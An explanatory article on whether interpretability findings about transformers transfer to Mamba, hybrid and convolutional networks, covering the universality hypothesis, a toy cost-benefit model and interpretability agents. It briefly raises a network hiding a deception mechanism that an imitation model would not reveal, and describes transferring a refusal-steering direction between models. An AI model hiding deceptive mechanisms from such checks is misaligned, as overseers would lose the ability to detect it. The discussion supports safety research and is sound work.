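# Whether deep study of one neural network architecture yields insights that carry over to others

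## Architectures, and what it means to understand a network

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a text or an image, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. People design its architecture, which consists of the types of layer, their sizes and how they connect. A training procedure then sets its weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside those layers, by adjusting them little by little to improve the outputs. Two networks with the same architecture can therefore compute different things, and a network's design reveals little about what it has learned. Mechanistic interpretability is the practice of examining and altering a trained network's internals to learn how it computes its outputs.

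Most of this work has studied the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute this focus to the dominance of transformers and to their modular, additive structure, which happens to suit this kind of analysis. It is much less clear how useful the work would be if the design changed. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) ask whether findings in one model will transfer to others, and point out that the answer may tell researchers how much of their current understanding will remain useful.

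The transformer design is already starting to change. A transformer's memory use grows with the length of the text and its computation grows with the square of the length, so engineers have looked for more efficient layers. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) still calls transformers the industry standard, but it lists several large hybrid models that mix attention layers with recurrent ones and perform as well as pure transformers with fewer resources.

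### A transformer layer

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a vector, that is, a list of numbers. In a transformer this vector is the start of the residual stream: the running vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. Write $h_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$. Leaving out a normalisation step, a layer does this:

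$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}(h'_\ell)$$

The residual stream at any depth is the starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added, so a researcher can split it into those contributions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and the layers exchange information only through it.

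The attention part, Attn, consists of several heads working side by side. A head moves information from one position to another. It multiplies each position's vector by three matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The weight that position $t$ gives to position $s$, which in a language model is never a later one, is then

$$a_{t,s} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

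where $d$ is the length of the query and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head averages the values with these weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the stream at $t$. Elhage and colleagues observe that the query and key matrices alone settle where a head looks, while the value and output matrices settle what it copies from there, so a researcher can study each pair separately.

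The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the MLP's neurons.

Everything in this description except the matrix entries is part of the architecture, but "transformer" still covers a family of designs. Barez and colleagues mention Meta's Llama 3, which has modified attention and a gated MLP, and DeepSeek-V3, which splits its MLPs into many "experts". Some design changes are so small that nobody treats them as a change of architecture.

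### A state-space layer

To produce the next token, a transformer keeps the keys and values of the whole preceding text in memory. A state-space model (SSM) keeps a summary instead: it is a recurrent architecture that carries past text forward in a state of fixed size. In the notation of Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, the core of the layer is

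$$x(t+1) = A(t)\,x(t) + B(t)\,u(t), \qquad y(t) = C(t)\,x(t)$$

Here $u(t)$ is the input at step $t$, a single number; $x(t)$ is the state, a list of $n$ numbers; and $y(t)$ is the output. The matrix $A(t)$ controls how much of the old state is kept, $B(t)$ controls how the input enters the state, and $C(t)$ controls how the output depends on the state. A layer runs many of these recurrences in parallel, one for each channel of its input vector.

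*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) treats sequence modelling as compression. Attention does not compress the text, which makes it effective but inefficient, whereas a recurrent model is limited by what its state retains. Earlier state-space models used the same $A$, $B$ and $C$ at every step, so they could not keep or drop a token based on its content. Mamba, now the best-studied family, computes these quantities from the current input. In the simplest case, the new state is $(1-g)$ times the old state plus $g$ times the input, where the gate $g$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the token. When $g$ is near 0 the layer ignores the token, and when $g$ is near 1 the token replaces the old state.

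The recurrence looks nothing like attention, but substituting it into itself, from an empty state, gives

$$y(t) = \sum_{s<t} C(t)\,A(t-1)\cdots A(s+1)\,B(s)\,u(s)$$

So each pair of positions $s$ and $t$ has a coefficient that determines how much the input at $s$ contributes to the output at $t$. This coefficient acts like the attention weight $a_{t,s}$, except that without a softmax, the coefficients need not be positive or sum to one. Several attempts to use transformer methods on Mamba start from this algebra.

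A Mamba network repeats one kind of block, with no attention or separate MLPs. Each block adds its output to a residual stream, as a transformer layer does. Inside the block, the input follows two paths. On one, a short convolution blends each position with the few positions just before it (three, in the small model that Wang and colleagues examined), and the result feeds into the recurrence. The other path produces a gate that multiplies the recurrence's output element by element. Tokens therefore mix locally in the convolution and over long distances through the recurrence's state.

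### Convolutional image networks

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from research on older networks, convolutional image classifiers, and above all on InceptionV1. A neuron in such a network takes a weighted sum over a small patch of the layer below, for example 5 by 5 positions, and applies ReLU. The network uses the same weights at every position in the image. Deeper neurons cover larger areas of the image because each combines inputs from neurons that already cover a patch. The weights don't change with the image, whereas an attention head or a Mamba layer mixes positions differently for different inputs. Convolutional classifiers also have no state that accumulates over a sequence and no purely additive residual stream. Elhage and colleagues note that even ResNets, the image networks closest to transformers in this respect, apply nonlinear functions to their residual streams.

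### Features, circuits and two tools

A feature is a direction or unit inside a network that stands for something identifiable in the input or output. The standard example is the curve detector, a neuron that fires for a curved edge at one orientation. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons, mostly in InceptionV1. Their paper *Zoom In* (2020) describes a family of curve detectors that together cover all orientations. Barez and colleagues ask that a feature match something in the input and that changing it also change the related behaviour.

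Features are described as directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues attribute this to superposition, in which a network spreads features over shared neurons to fit more of them. This is possible because a space of $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones, and the overlap does little harm as long as the features rarely occur together.

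A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out a recognisable computation. In InceptionV1, for instance, a car detector combines window features at the top of its patch with wheel features at the bottom.

If features overlap, researchers need a way to pull them apart. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small auxiliary network that rewrites a model's activations (the values inside it on a given input) as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For an activation vector $h$, the encoder computes the strength of each feature $i$, and the decoder rebuilds the vector:

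$$f_i(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^{enc}\cdot h + b_i), \qquad \hat h = \sum_i f_i(h)\, w_i^{dec}$$

Training minimises the error $\|h-\hat h\|^2$ plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. Wang and colleagues expanded vectors of 768 numbers into dictionaries of 24,576 features, some of which are active only on digits or on a punctuation mark. Barez and colleagues warn that a dictionary can reconstruct the activations well and still fail to capture how the model computes with them.

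Researchers therefore use a second tool, causal intervention, in which they change or remove an internal value and measure the effect on the output. For example, with the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", a researcher can zero out the attention weights from the last token to "Beats Music" and see whether the right answer becomes less likely. This is called attention knockout.

### The universality hypothesis

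Olah and colleagues made three claims about neural networks, which they called speculative. Two concerned features and circuits, and the third became known as the universality hypothesis: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They said they had only anecdotal evidence for it, but they thought it mattered a good deal whether it was true. If the hypothesis held in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and look for the entries in each new model. If it was mostly false, researchers would have to pick a handful of socially important models to study and "hope they stop changing every year". Olah and colleagues also allowed for intermediate cases, where some lessons transfer and researchers must learn others from scratch.

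Barez and colleagues separate two versions of the conjecture. Weak universality holds that models learn the same algorithms, possibly with different internal representations. Strong universality adds that the representations also converge. They find the weak version better supported. If only the weak version is true, even a complete account of one model may fail for another. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) notes that work on attention heads in language models often takes some kind of universality for granted.

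### Four things that might carry over

Universality is a conjecture about networks. Even if networks with a new architecture turned out quite different inside, a research field's techniques, ideas and people could remain useful for studying them.

Some findings recur across architectures. Olah and colleagues saw curve detectors in four convolutional designs, and *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports them in image models built on attention, where lines at different angles again combine to form the curve. Other findings depend on one part of the design. Wang and colleagues found that Mamba often writes a token's information into the state one position late, and they traced the delay to the short convolution. Mamba-3 does not have this convolution, which researchers had thought recurrent language models needed. Lahoti and colleagues replaced it mainly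 by letting the previous input enter the recurrence alongside the current one. We cannot tell from the earlier finding whether the new recurrence produces a similar delay.

Whether a technique carries over to other architectures depends on which parts of a network it needs. A sparse autoencoder needs only a collection of vectors, so it is architecture-general, meaning usable on networks of many designs. Researchers had used it mainly on language models when *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied it to InceptionV1, an older image network. The autoencoder recovered features matching the known curve detectors and found new ones for orientations at which no neuron responded. Comparing two models MLP neuron by MLP neuron is closer to architecture-bound, meaning usable only on networks of one design, because Mamba has hardly any counterpart to those neurons.

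Concepts, the ideas that frame the questions, vary in how widely they apply. Olah and colleagues described superposition after finding that InceptionV1 spreads a car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs. The same idea now motivates the use of sparse autoencoders in language models, even though these models have no car or dog detectors of that kind. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. The residual stream is a concept that applies to fewer architectures. It fits Mamba because Mamba's blocks, like a transformer's, add up their outputs, but it fits InceptionV1 badly.

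Research skill, the ability to choose a tractable question or spot a bad explanation, is the hardest of the four to document. Chris Olah was the first author of *Zoom In* and, twenty-one months later, the corresponding author of the transformer paper by Elhage and colleagues. This is consistent with skill carrying over, but it is a single career, and nobody knows how a team without the earlier experience would have done. Elhage and colleagues write that transformers had to be approached "in a pretty different way" from InceptionV1, so Olah probably did not bring a ready-made procedure from the earlier work.

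The question of whether an insight transfers can therefore have several answers, even within a single experiment. Endy and colleagues applied attention knockout, which other researchers had devised for transformers, to Mamba, using 672 facts that all the compared models could complete. The method carried over after some adaptation. The first version of Mamba has no attention weights to delete, so they set to zero the coefficients that link pairs of positions in the unrolled recurrence. One finding also carried over. In every model, blocking the flow of information from the subject (such as "Beats Music") to the last token in the later-middle layers made the correct answer clearly less likely.

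Other findings did not carry over. GPT-2, the transformer in the main comparison, relied on the relation words ("is owned by") in its very early layers, while the Mamba models relied on them only in later layers. GPT-2 also relied on the first token of the text, whatever it was, and the Mamba models did not. In the first version of Mamba, blocking the last token's link to itself in the final layers raised the probability of the correct answer to nearly 1, which Endy and colleagues found surprising and did not explain. They could see these differences only because the method still worked on the new architecture.

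## The arguments for studying one architecture deeply and for spreading the effort

Attention knockout could also be applied to Mamba, but some of the findings it had produced in transformers did not hold there. Researchers have to decide what to study now, without knowing how much will carry over to the next architecture. They can spend years on the transformer, or they can put part of that time into other architectures and into methods that work on any network. Much of the argument has taken place in forum posts and comments by people who work on AI safety and want to understand future systems well enough to spot dangerous behaviour. The reasoning is mostly informal, and experiments bear on only some of its premises.

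### The case for depth

The main argument for studying one architecture deeply is that the first explanation of how a language model works is expected to be much harder to reach than the second. Nobody knows how to write an ordinary program that speaks English, and researchers cannot yet explain how even GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, does it. Supporters compare the task to understanding alien minds. The first would be baffling, but anyone who understood it would have some idea what to look for in the next. Supporters would welcome a method that works on every architecture, but they don't think researchers should insist on one.

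The obvious objection is that the field has already moved once, from InceptionV1 to transformers, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues had to approach transformers quite differently. Supporters answer that an image classifier is far less capable than a language model, so understanding one was a much smaller step. That is reasonable, but it means the change can't count in favour of the argument either. Mamba is a fairer test because it is a language model, but the test is incomplete because the argument starts from a full explanation of a transformer, which nobody has.

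The comparison with aliens also assumes that the two minds have something in common. Supporters think they do, because large networks of different designs seem to learn partly similar algorithms when they train on the same data. This view is close to the weak version of the universality hypothesis. Supporters want to understand these algorithms, whichever layers implement them.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives this premise mixed support. It compares language models using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score that is near 1 when two models arrange the same inputs in a similar way internally and near 0 when they don't. The score was 0.875 in the layers before the models settle on an answer and 0.274 in the layers after. The paper concludes that findings about how models process their input, such as how they recall facts, should carry over to other architectures, while findings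 about reasoning in the late layers probably won't. But neither score establishes whether the models compute in the same way. Two models can arrange their inputs alike and compute differently, and the paper reports shared features that had no causal effect on the output. Two models could also run the same algorithm on quite different internal representations.

The same paper found a difference between two kinds of transformer. In standard multi-head attention, each head has its own keys and values. In grouped-query attention, which many newer models use to save memory, several heads share them. Intervening on the single most influential head flipped between 43 and 63 per cent of answers in the multi-head models, but only 20 per cent in the grouped-query ones. Most published work on circuits used multi-head models, so even researchers who study only transformers may find that some of it does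 not hold for newer models.

Methods developed on one architecture may stay useful longer than the findings. A common example is ROME, a technique for editing a single fact in a transformer's weights. It is specific to transformers, but it works by tracing which internal values cause an output and then making a very simple change to one weight matrix, and neither step requires attention. Adapting a method still takes work. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have adapted several transformer techniques to state-space models with varying success. They also list questions that did not come up for transformers, such as how a recurrent state stores and updates information, and how to trace a cause through a long series of updates.

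Some supporters add that nobody needs to understand every AI system. If researchers understood one model at each level of capability, people could use that model and avoid the opaque ones. Researchers could then pick the architecture that suits them. But it would be hard to persuade developers to choose the well-understood model when an opaque one was cheaper to run, since cost is a large part of why engineers are moving away from plain transformers.

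### The case for spreading the effort

People who argue for breadth often imagine that, after researchers have spent years studying how transformers work, someone finds a version of the LSTM, a recurrent network from the 1990s, that runs well on parallel hardware and scales better. Everyone then switches to it. As an LSTM reads text, parts of the same layer can exchange information many times, which they cannot do in a transformer. This might encourage the network to reuse components or learn search algorithms, and explanations of transformers might then be of little help in understanding it.

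One suggested remedy is to train a larger transformer to imitate the new network, including its intermediate values, and study the imitation with existing tools. However, Barez and colleagues describe how two networks can produce the same outputs through different computations. The original might therefore have a mechanism for deception even if researchers found none in the imitation.

Another argument for breadth is that a method that works on several architectures is less likely to be picking up a quirk of one of them. If the same procedure finds the same algorithm in a transformer and in Mamba, the algorithm probably reflects what both models learned about language. Supporters of depth partly agree, but they regard generality as weak evidence, because sparse autoencoders are general and can still miss how a model computes.

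A method that must run on any network will probably reveal less about the transformers people use today, because it can't exploit the separate matrices inside an attention head. But specialisation can narrow researchers' interests as well as their methods. Some people in the field complain that interpretability researchers drift towards problems that matter only within their own framework. If they are right, some of the skill that deep study is supposed to build may transfer to other architectures less well than its supporters hope.

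### Sceptics who expect a different kind of AI

The worry about wasted work is strongest among people who doubt that language models will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Steven Byrnes argues for this view in detail in *Foom & Doom 1*. He reasons that the human brain learns to do science and run companies, yet its design must be simple enough to fit in the genome. He concludes that there is a fairly simple learning algorithm that language models don't have and people have not yet discovered, and that someone will eventually find it.

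Byrnes expects this to happen abruptly. He guesses that a human-level system of the new kind could train on something like one gaming graphics card, and that 0 to 30 person-years of research would separate the first impressive version from superintelligence. He also estimates that more than 95 per cent of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. If Byrnes is right, interpretability researchers would have very little time to study the new system before it became dangerous, and would have spent most of their preparation on language models.

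State-space models such as Mamba, and hybrid language models, learn from the same text and for the same task as transformers. On Byrnes's view they are therefore also the wrong kind of AI, so his argument isn't a reason to switch to them. Someone who accepts it has a reason to look for methods that apply to very different learning systems, but much less reason to spread their effort across several language model designs, because that protects against a smaller kind of change.

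A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* objected that a weaker version of any new paradigm would come first. Developers might combine it with language models, and it would probably need huge amounts of computation before anyone learned to run it efficiently. Researchers would then have a period in which to study mixed systems, and some of what they knew about language models would still apply. Byrnes replied that the brain's other components are either irrelevant to language models or already familiar to the people who build them, so there is little to add. Whether interpretability researchers will have time to adapt depends on which view is right.

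Byrnes does not ask researchers to abandon language models. In the thread *Can you expand your argument why LLM will not reach AGI?*, Byrnes admits being "not that confident" and calls it very reasonable to prepare in case language models do reach AGI.

*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, offers a rough estimate of when a new paradigm might arrive. It uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted $a$ years can expect to last about $a$ more. In a common form of the rule, the chance that it ends within the next $t$ years is

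$$p(t) = \frac{t}{a+t}$$

The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives a 25 per cent chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50 per cent chance within nine, matching the essay's figures. These are starting guesses, because the rule uses only the transformer's age. The essay suggests that the real wait will probably be shorter, because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast. But it argues that leading laboratories won't risk a new paradigm while language models keep improving with scale.

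### How far leading models had moved by late 2026

Smaller changes are already under way. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, the AI writer Sebastian Raschka remarks on how similar DeepSeek V3 (2024) and Llama 4 (2025) still look to GPT-2. Engineers have refined the same design by changing how the model represents word order, letting attention heads share keys and values, and replacing the nonlinear function in the MLP.

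Linear attention is a larger departure. It drops the softmax, so the weight that position $t$ gives to position $s$ is simply $q_t \cdot k_s$. The sum over past positions then collapses into a matrix that the layer can update as it goes:

$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} (q_t \cdot k_s)\, v_s = S_t\, q_t, \qquad S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}$$

The matrix $S_t$ stays the same size however long the text is, so the layer is now recurrent and closely related to a state-space layer. Gated DeltaNet, a popular version, also lets old contents fade and erases some or all of what the matrix holds under a key before writing a new value there.

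Many recent open models combine such layers with ordinary attention. Raschka's list *attention mechanism distribution* includes 15 of these models, among them Qwen3.5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash. It also includes 7 models that use Mamba-2 or similar recurrent layers. The largest of these 7 models is Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 550 billion parameters. According to *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026), developers of frontier models either keep a few full attention layers or use attention limited to a window of recent text. The same paper reports that linear attention becomes faster than softmax attention at about 8,000 tokens.

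The proportion of attention layers is fairly consistent. Qwen3.5 repeats a pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one full attention layer (*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, 2026). Qwen3.8-27B has the same ratio, with 48 DeltaNet layers and 16 attention layers (Raschka, *LLM Architecture Gallery*). The 7-billion-parameter version of Zamba2, which builds on Mamba-2, includes attention in only 13 of 81 layer positions.

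Developers have moved in different directions. *SpectralShift* (2026) lists MiniMax-01 among the models that adopted linear attention, but *LLM Architecture Evolution* (2025) records that its successor, MiniMax-M2, went back to full attention. Other developers have kept attention and made it more efficient. ERNIE 5.5 Flash, from November 2026, has 37 layers of heavily compressed attention and 6 layers of sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones.

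There is less evidence that laboratories are adopting more radical ideas. In *What Comes After Transformers?*, Lorica (2026) interviewed Zuzanna Stamirowska, who runs Pathway, about models that reason in "latent space", meaning in their internal vectors instead of in written steps. Pathway is building such models, but the interview isn't evidence that leading laboratories have taken up the idea. The layer designs of the strongest closed models are trade secrets, so outsiders can't say how far those designs have changed.

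Interpretability researchers can use their existing tools on the residual stream, the MLPs and the attention heads that a hybrid keeps. But in a model like Qwen3.5, three quarters of the layers that move information between positions have no softmax attention pattern to inspect, so researchers need new tools to trace a circuit through those layers. Hybrids also have behaviour that researchers could not find by studying a model in which every layer has full attention. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* describes unusually large internal values that spike just before the full attention layers and level off in between.

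### A toy calculation

A small calculation shows how these considerations trade off. All the values in it are invented for illustration. Suppose that deep work on transformers is worth $D$ if the architecture stays the same, and that general work is worth $G$ whatever happens. The architecture changes with probability $p$, and a share $s$ of the deep work's value survives the change. Depth is the better choice if

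$$D(1-p) + D\,p\,s = D(1 - p + ps) > G$$

Let $D = 10$, $G = 6$ and $p = 0.5$. The left side is then $5 + 5s$, so the two options tie at $s = 0.2$. Depth wins if more than a fifth of its value survives. For other probabilities the tie comes at

$$s^{*} = 1 - \frac{1 - G/D}{p}$$

When this value is zero or negative, studying one architecture deeply does at least as well as spreading the effort, even if a change of architecture makes all the findings useless. The table uses the Lindy formula above to convert each probability into a number of years.

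| Chance of a change, $p$ | Years ahead, by the Lindy formula | Share $s$ that must survive for a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 | none: depth wins even at $s = 0$ |
| 0.40 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 9 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 27 | 0.47 |

With these values, someone who expects interpretability to matter most in the next few years should choose depth almost regardless of $s$. Someone planning for the 2040s should choose it only if they expect much of what is learned to carry over to other architectures.

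The values of $p$ and $s$ in the formula are linked, because both depend on what counts as a change. A shift to hybrids is likely, since many open models have already made it, and it leaves much of a transformer in place. A shift to a brain-like system is less certain and would leave much less. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of a mild change that preserves 80 per cent of the value, and a 10 per cent chance of a radical one that preserves nothing. Depth is then worth $10 \times (0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.8) = 8$, which is more than 6. Swapping the two probabilities reduces it to 4.8. People who seem to disagree about the value of deep work may therefore just be imagining different changes.

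They may also disagree about which future matters more. Byrnes regards the period before the new paradigm as the lesser problem. Someone who agrees could count outcomes after a change three times as heavily. With the other values unchanged, depth scores $10(0.5 + 1.5s)$ and general work scores $6(0.5 + 1.5) = 12$, so the share $s$ needed for a tie rises from 0.2 to 0.47.

Experiments can provide some evidence about $s$, at least for particular tools. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested 110 pairs of models from five families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. One of their tools was a refusal direction, a vector that makes a model more likely to refuse a request when added to its residual stream. They found the direction in one model and transferred it to another through a map between the two residual streams, fitted using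 only unlabelled prompts.

The transferred direction had 54 per cent of the effect of the second model's own refusal direction when Armstrong and colleagues fitted the map on ordinary questions. This rose to 102 per cent after they added unlabelled prompts of the kind the tool operates on. Control directions had at most 1 per cent of the effect.

For this tool, then, $s$ looks close to 1, though a few extra prompts are needed. But a refusal direction gives researchers control over only one behaviour. That it works in a second model is only weak evidence that the same process produces refusals in both, and deep study aims to explain such processes. Success between these families also does not guarantee success between an attention model and a recurrent one, although both have residual streams to which researchers could fit a map.

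The calculation also compares only two extremes, with everyone doing deep work or everyone doing general work. The first few people to study a neglected architecture probably learn more than the same number joining a crowded field. A research community could therefore favour depth overall and still gain by moving some people to neglected architectures.

### What AI agents would change

The argument so far assumes that people do the analysis and that it is slow. Critics of mechanistic interpretability have long complained that manual analysis does not scale, and some have argued that automating the search for hypotheses should come first. If AI agents could repeat years of analysis on a new architecture in a few days, losing the old findings would matter much less. In the toy calculation, suppose that agents can rebuild, with little effort, a share $r$ of the findings lost when the architecture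 changes. The surviving share then rises from $s$ to $s + (1-s)r$, so even if no findings survive by themselves, deep study of one architecture does as well as general work once agents can rebuild a fifth of them.

Language model agents can already do part of this work. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave agents 84 small transformer circuits with 163 components whose roles were known. The agent observed each component's activity, proposed a role for it, and wrote code to test the proposal by intervening on the component. If the test failed, the agent tried another hypothesis.

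The best agent chose the right role from five options for 79 per cent of components, compared with 44 per cent for always choosing the most common role. The best score for identifying what a whole circuit did was 83 per cent, but no agent scored above 0.59 out of 1 for its written descriptions of the components. The agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained 8 of 10 components in a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a model trained in the ordinary way.

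Most of the failures came in testing. The stronger models usually proposed sensible hypotheses but planned incomplete tests, wrote code that crashed, or left the question unresolved. GPT-5.4 made the soundest plans, but only 52 per cent of its code runs finished without an error. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores probably understate what agents can do now.

However, the set-up was easier than a new architecture would be. Khan and colleagues told the agents which components formed the circuit and supplied helper code built on TransformerLens, a software library for examining transformers. They also left out two tasks based on a famous circuit because an agent might remember the published answer. An agent facing an unfamiliar architecture would have no published answers to remember, so a high score on well-known transformer circuits may not predict how it would do there.

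Other projects fill in some of the missing steps. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) presents an agent that picks out candidate features itself and then refines its explanations of them. Existing programs for finding circuits start from scratch on every new behaviour, so work on one circuit doesn't help with the next. *MechRL* (2026) instead trains an agent to remove connections from a model's computation graph, and rewards it when the remaining circuit still accounts for the behaviour. The hope is that the agent will learn a procedure that also works on behaviours it has not seen. Such a procedure would be a machine counterpart to research skill, but even if it works on new behaviours in one architecture, it may still fail on another.

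Checking the results remains difficult. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compares an agent's conclusions with those of human experts on six published circuit analyses. It notes that these systems' outputs can vary a good deal from run to run and that there is often no certain answer to compare them with. If people can't tell which of an agent's explanations are right, $r$ may be lower than it looks.

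It is also unclear how much agents gain from looking inside a model. Barez and colleagues cite work in which current tools for examining a model's internals, such as models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, gave agents no clear advantage over testing behaviour alone. If that remains true, agents might investigate a new architecture mainly through its inputs and outputs, which hardly requires knowing how its layers are designed. Deep work on transformers would then lose some of its value even if the architecture never changed.

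Cheap agents would also weaken the case for depth in some respects, because they could analyse today's transformers and make it less urgent for people to do so by hand. The agents would still need software for intervening on unfamiliar layers, and examples with known answers for checking their explanations. The 84 circuits had known answers because they derive from a compiler that turns short, readable programs into transformers. Someone would have to build an equivalent compiler to run the same test on state-space models, and it would be most useful if it existed before a change of architecture.

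## From image networks to language models, 2020 to 2024

Around 2021, the field's main focus moved from InceptionV1, which sorts photographs into categories, to transformer language models, which predict the next token. Three years later, a researcher took tools developed for language models back to InceptionV1. This history offers some evidence about how much of the field's knowledge survives a change of architecture, which is hard to settle by argument. The test is imperfect because the data and the task changed along with the architecture, so when something did not carry over, the architecture may not have been the reason.

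### Seven tests for a curve detector

Chris Olah began trying to explain neurons through their weights in 2018, and several colleagues at OpenAI joined the project. Many researchers doubted that neurons stood for anything a person could name, and some believed that image networks mainly detected texture. Curve detectors made a good test case because they are only a little more complicated than edge detectors, which nearly everyone accepted, and because artificial curves are easy to draw. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) recall that they expected to understand this family of ten neurons in a week but spent months on it.

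Olah and colleagues list seven tests of whether a neuron detects curves, several of them taken from research on animal vision. None of the tests is specific to curves. The right-hand column of the table adds the form each test would take in a language model.

| Test | What the researchers did with curve detectors | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Adjusted an image until the neuron fired as strongly as possible, and got curves | Hard to apply, because tokens can't change in small steps |
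| Dataset examples | Looked at real images that made the neuron fire strongly or moderately | Works with passages of text |
| Synthetic examples | Drew curves with many angles, radii and backgrounds | Works with invented text, such as repeated random tokens |
| Joint tuning | Rotated an image and watched the next neuron in the family take over | Needs a property that varies along a scale, as angle does |
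| Implementation | Read a curve-detecting procedure from the incoming weights | Needs inputs that researchers already understand |
| Use | Checked that later neurons for circles and spirals rely on the curve detectors | Needs later units that researchers already understand |
| Handwritten circuit | Set the weights by hand and compared the result with the original | Needs a nearly complete account of the circuit |

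Nick Cammarata examined one of the ten neurons most closely. He sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and unrelated images, without seeing how strongly the neuron had fired. The neuron fired strongly in response to curves, but it rarely fired strongly, and it was active at all in only 11 per cent of cases. When Cammarata and colleagues weighted each case by the strength of the response, curves and imperfect curves made up 55 per cent of the total. Some of the remainder were faint curves that Cammarata had missed. Simple drawings of curves could raise the neuron's response to 24 standard deviations above its average, though barely visible changes to a drawing could also shift the response by several standard deviations.

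The weights explain how the neuron does this. A grid of 5 by 5 weights connects each early curve detector to each later one. When two detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve, so the later neuron fires when the earlier one finds short pieces of arc along that path. Early detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit it. The same pattern appears, rotated, for neurons that prefer other angles. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used these ideas to set the weights of a small network by hand, and its neurons responded to drawn curves much as the originals did. This is good evidence for the account, because a mistaken one would be unlikely to produce a working curve detector. The account is incomplete, however, because the original network also has many smaller weights that Olah and colleagues could not explain.

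After months of detailed work on one network, Cammarata and colleagues sorted their techniques by how widely they applied. Using artificial stimuli and editing a circuit to disable a neuron's behaviour would work for neurons in general. The rotating weights and the handmade network were relevant only to some families of neurons, and a couple of techniques only to curves.

### What transformers required

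In 2021, Elhage and colleagues turned to transformers, wanting to do for language models something like what the earlier project had done for InceptionV1. They kept the idea that a network contains circuits a person can work out from its weights. Other researchers had been cataloguing attention patterns for years and had already found much of the mathematics they used. Elhage and colleagues thought their work differed mainly in its goal of explaining a computation from end to end. That goal came from the InceptionV1 project but did not depend on convolution.

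The techniques carried over less well. *Feature Visualization* (2017) had introduced many readers to a method of generating an image that shows what a part of a network responds to. The method changes pixels a little at a time. Text cannot be changed this way, because each token is one item from a fixed list. There is no slightly different token to try next, and a mixture of several tokens is not text. Interpreting the generated images also takes practice, and that skill was of little use with language models. For transformers, Elhage and colleagues relied on displays of attention patterns and tables of tokens.

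Reading convolution weights also did not carry over to language models. The grid of weights between two curve detectors is easy to read because it matches the layout of the image. The same 25 numbers in a list would be much harder to interpret. Elhage and colleagues proved that attention is a generalisation of convolution. A head that always attends to the token three places back acts as the convolution weight at that distance, and a set of such heads can reproduce a whole convolution. But a head can also choose positions by content, for example by attending to the previous verb, and then there is no fixed grid to draw.

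In their place, Elhage and colleagues developed a way to expand a transformer into separate paths. They started with models of at most two layers and left out the MLPs. In a model with one layer, and ignoring normalisation, the scores for the token that follows position $t$ are

$$\mathrm{scores}_t = W_U W_E\,x_t + \sum_h \sum_{s\le t} a^h_{t,s}\; W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\,x_s$$

Here $x_s$ indicates the token at position $s$, $W_E$ turns a token into its starting vector, and $W_U$ turns the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Head $h$ has attention weight $a^h_{t,s}$, and $W^h_{OV}$ is the product of its value and output matrices. The part before the sum depends only on the current token and captures patterns such as "Obama" often following "Barack".

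In the rest of the formula, the product $W_U W^h_{OV} W_E$ is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. It shows how attending to one token changes the score of another. A second table of the same size, built from the head's query and key matrices, shows how strongly one token attends to another. Both tables relate tokens to tokens, so a researcher can read them without understanding anything in between. With two layers, heads can also work together, and Elhage and colleagues used the method to find induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

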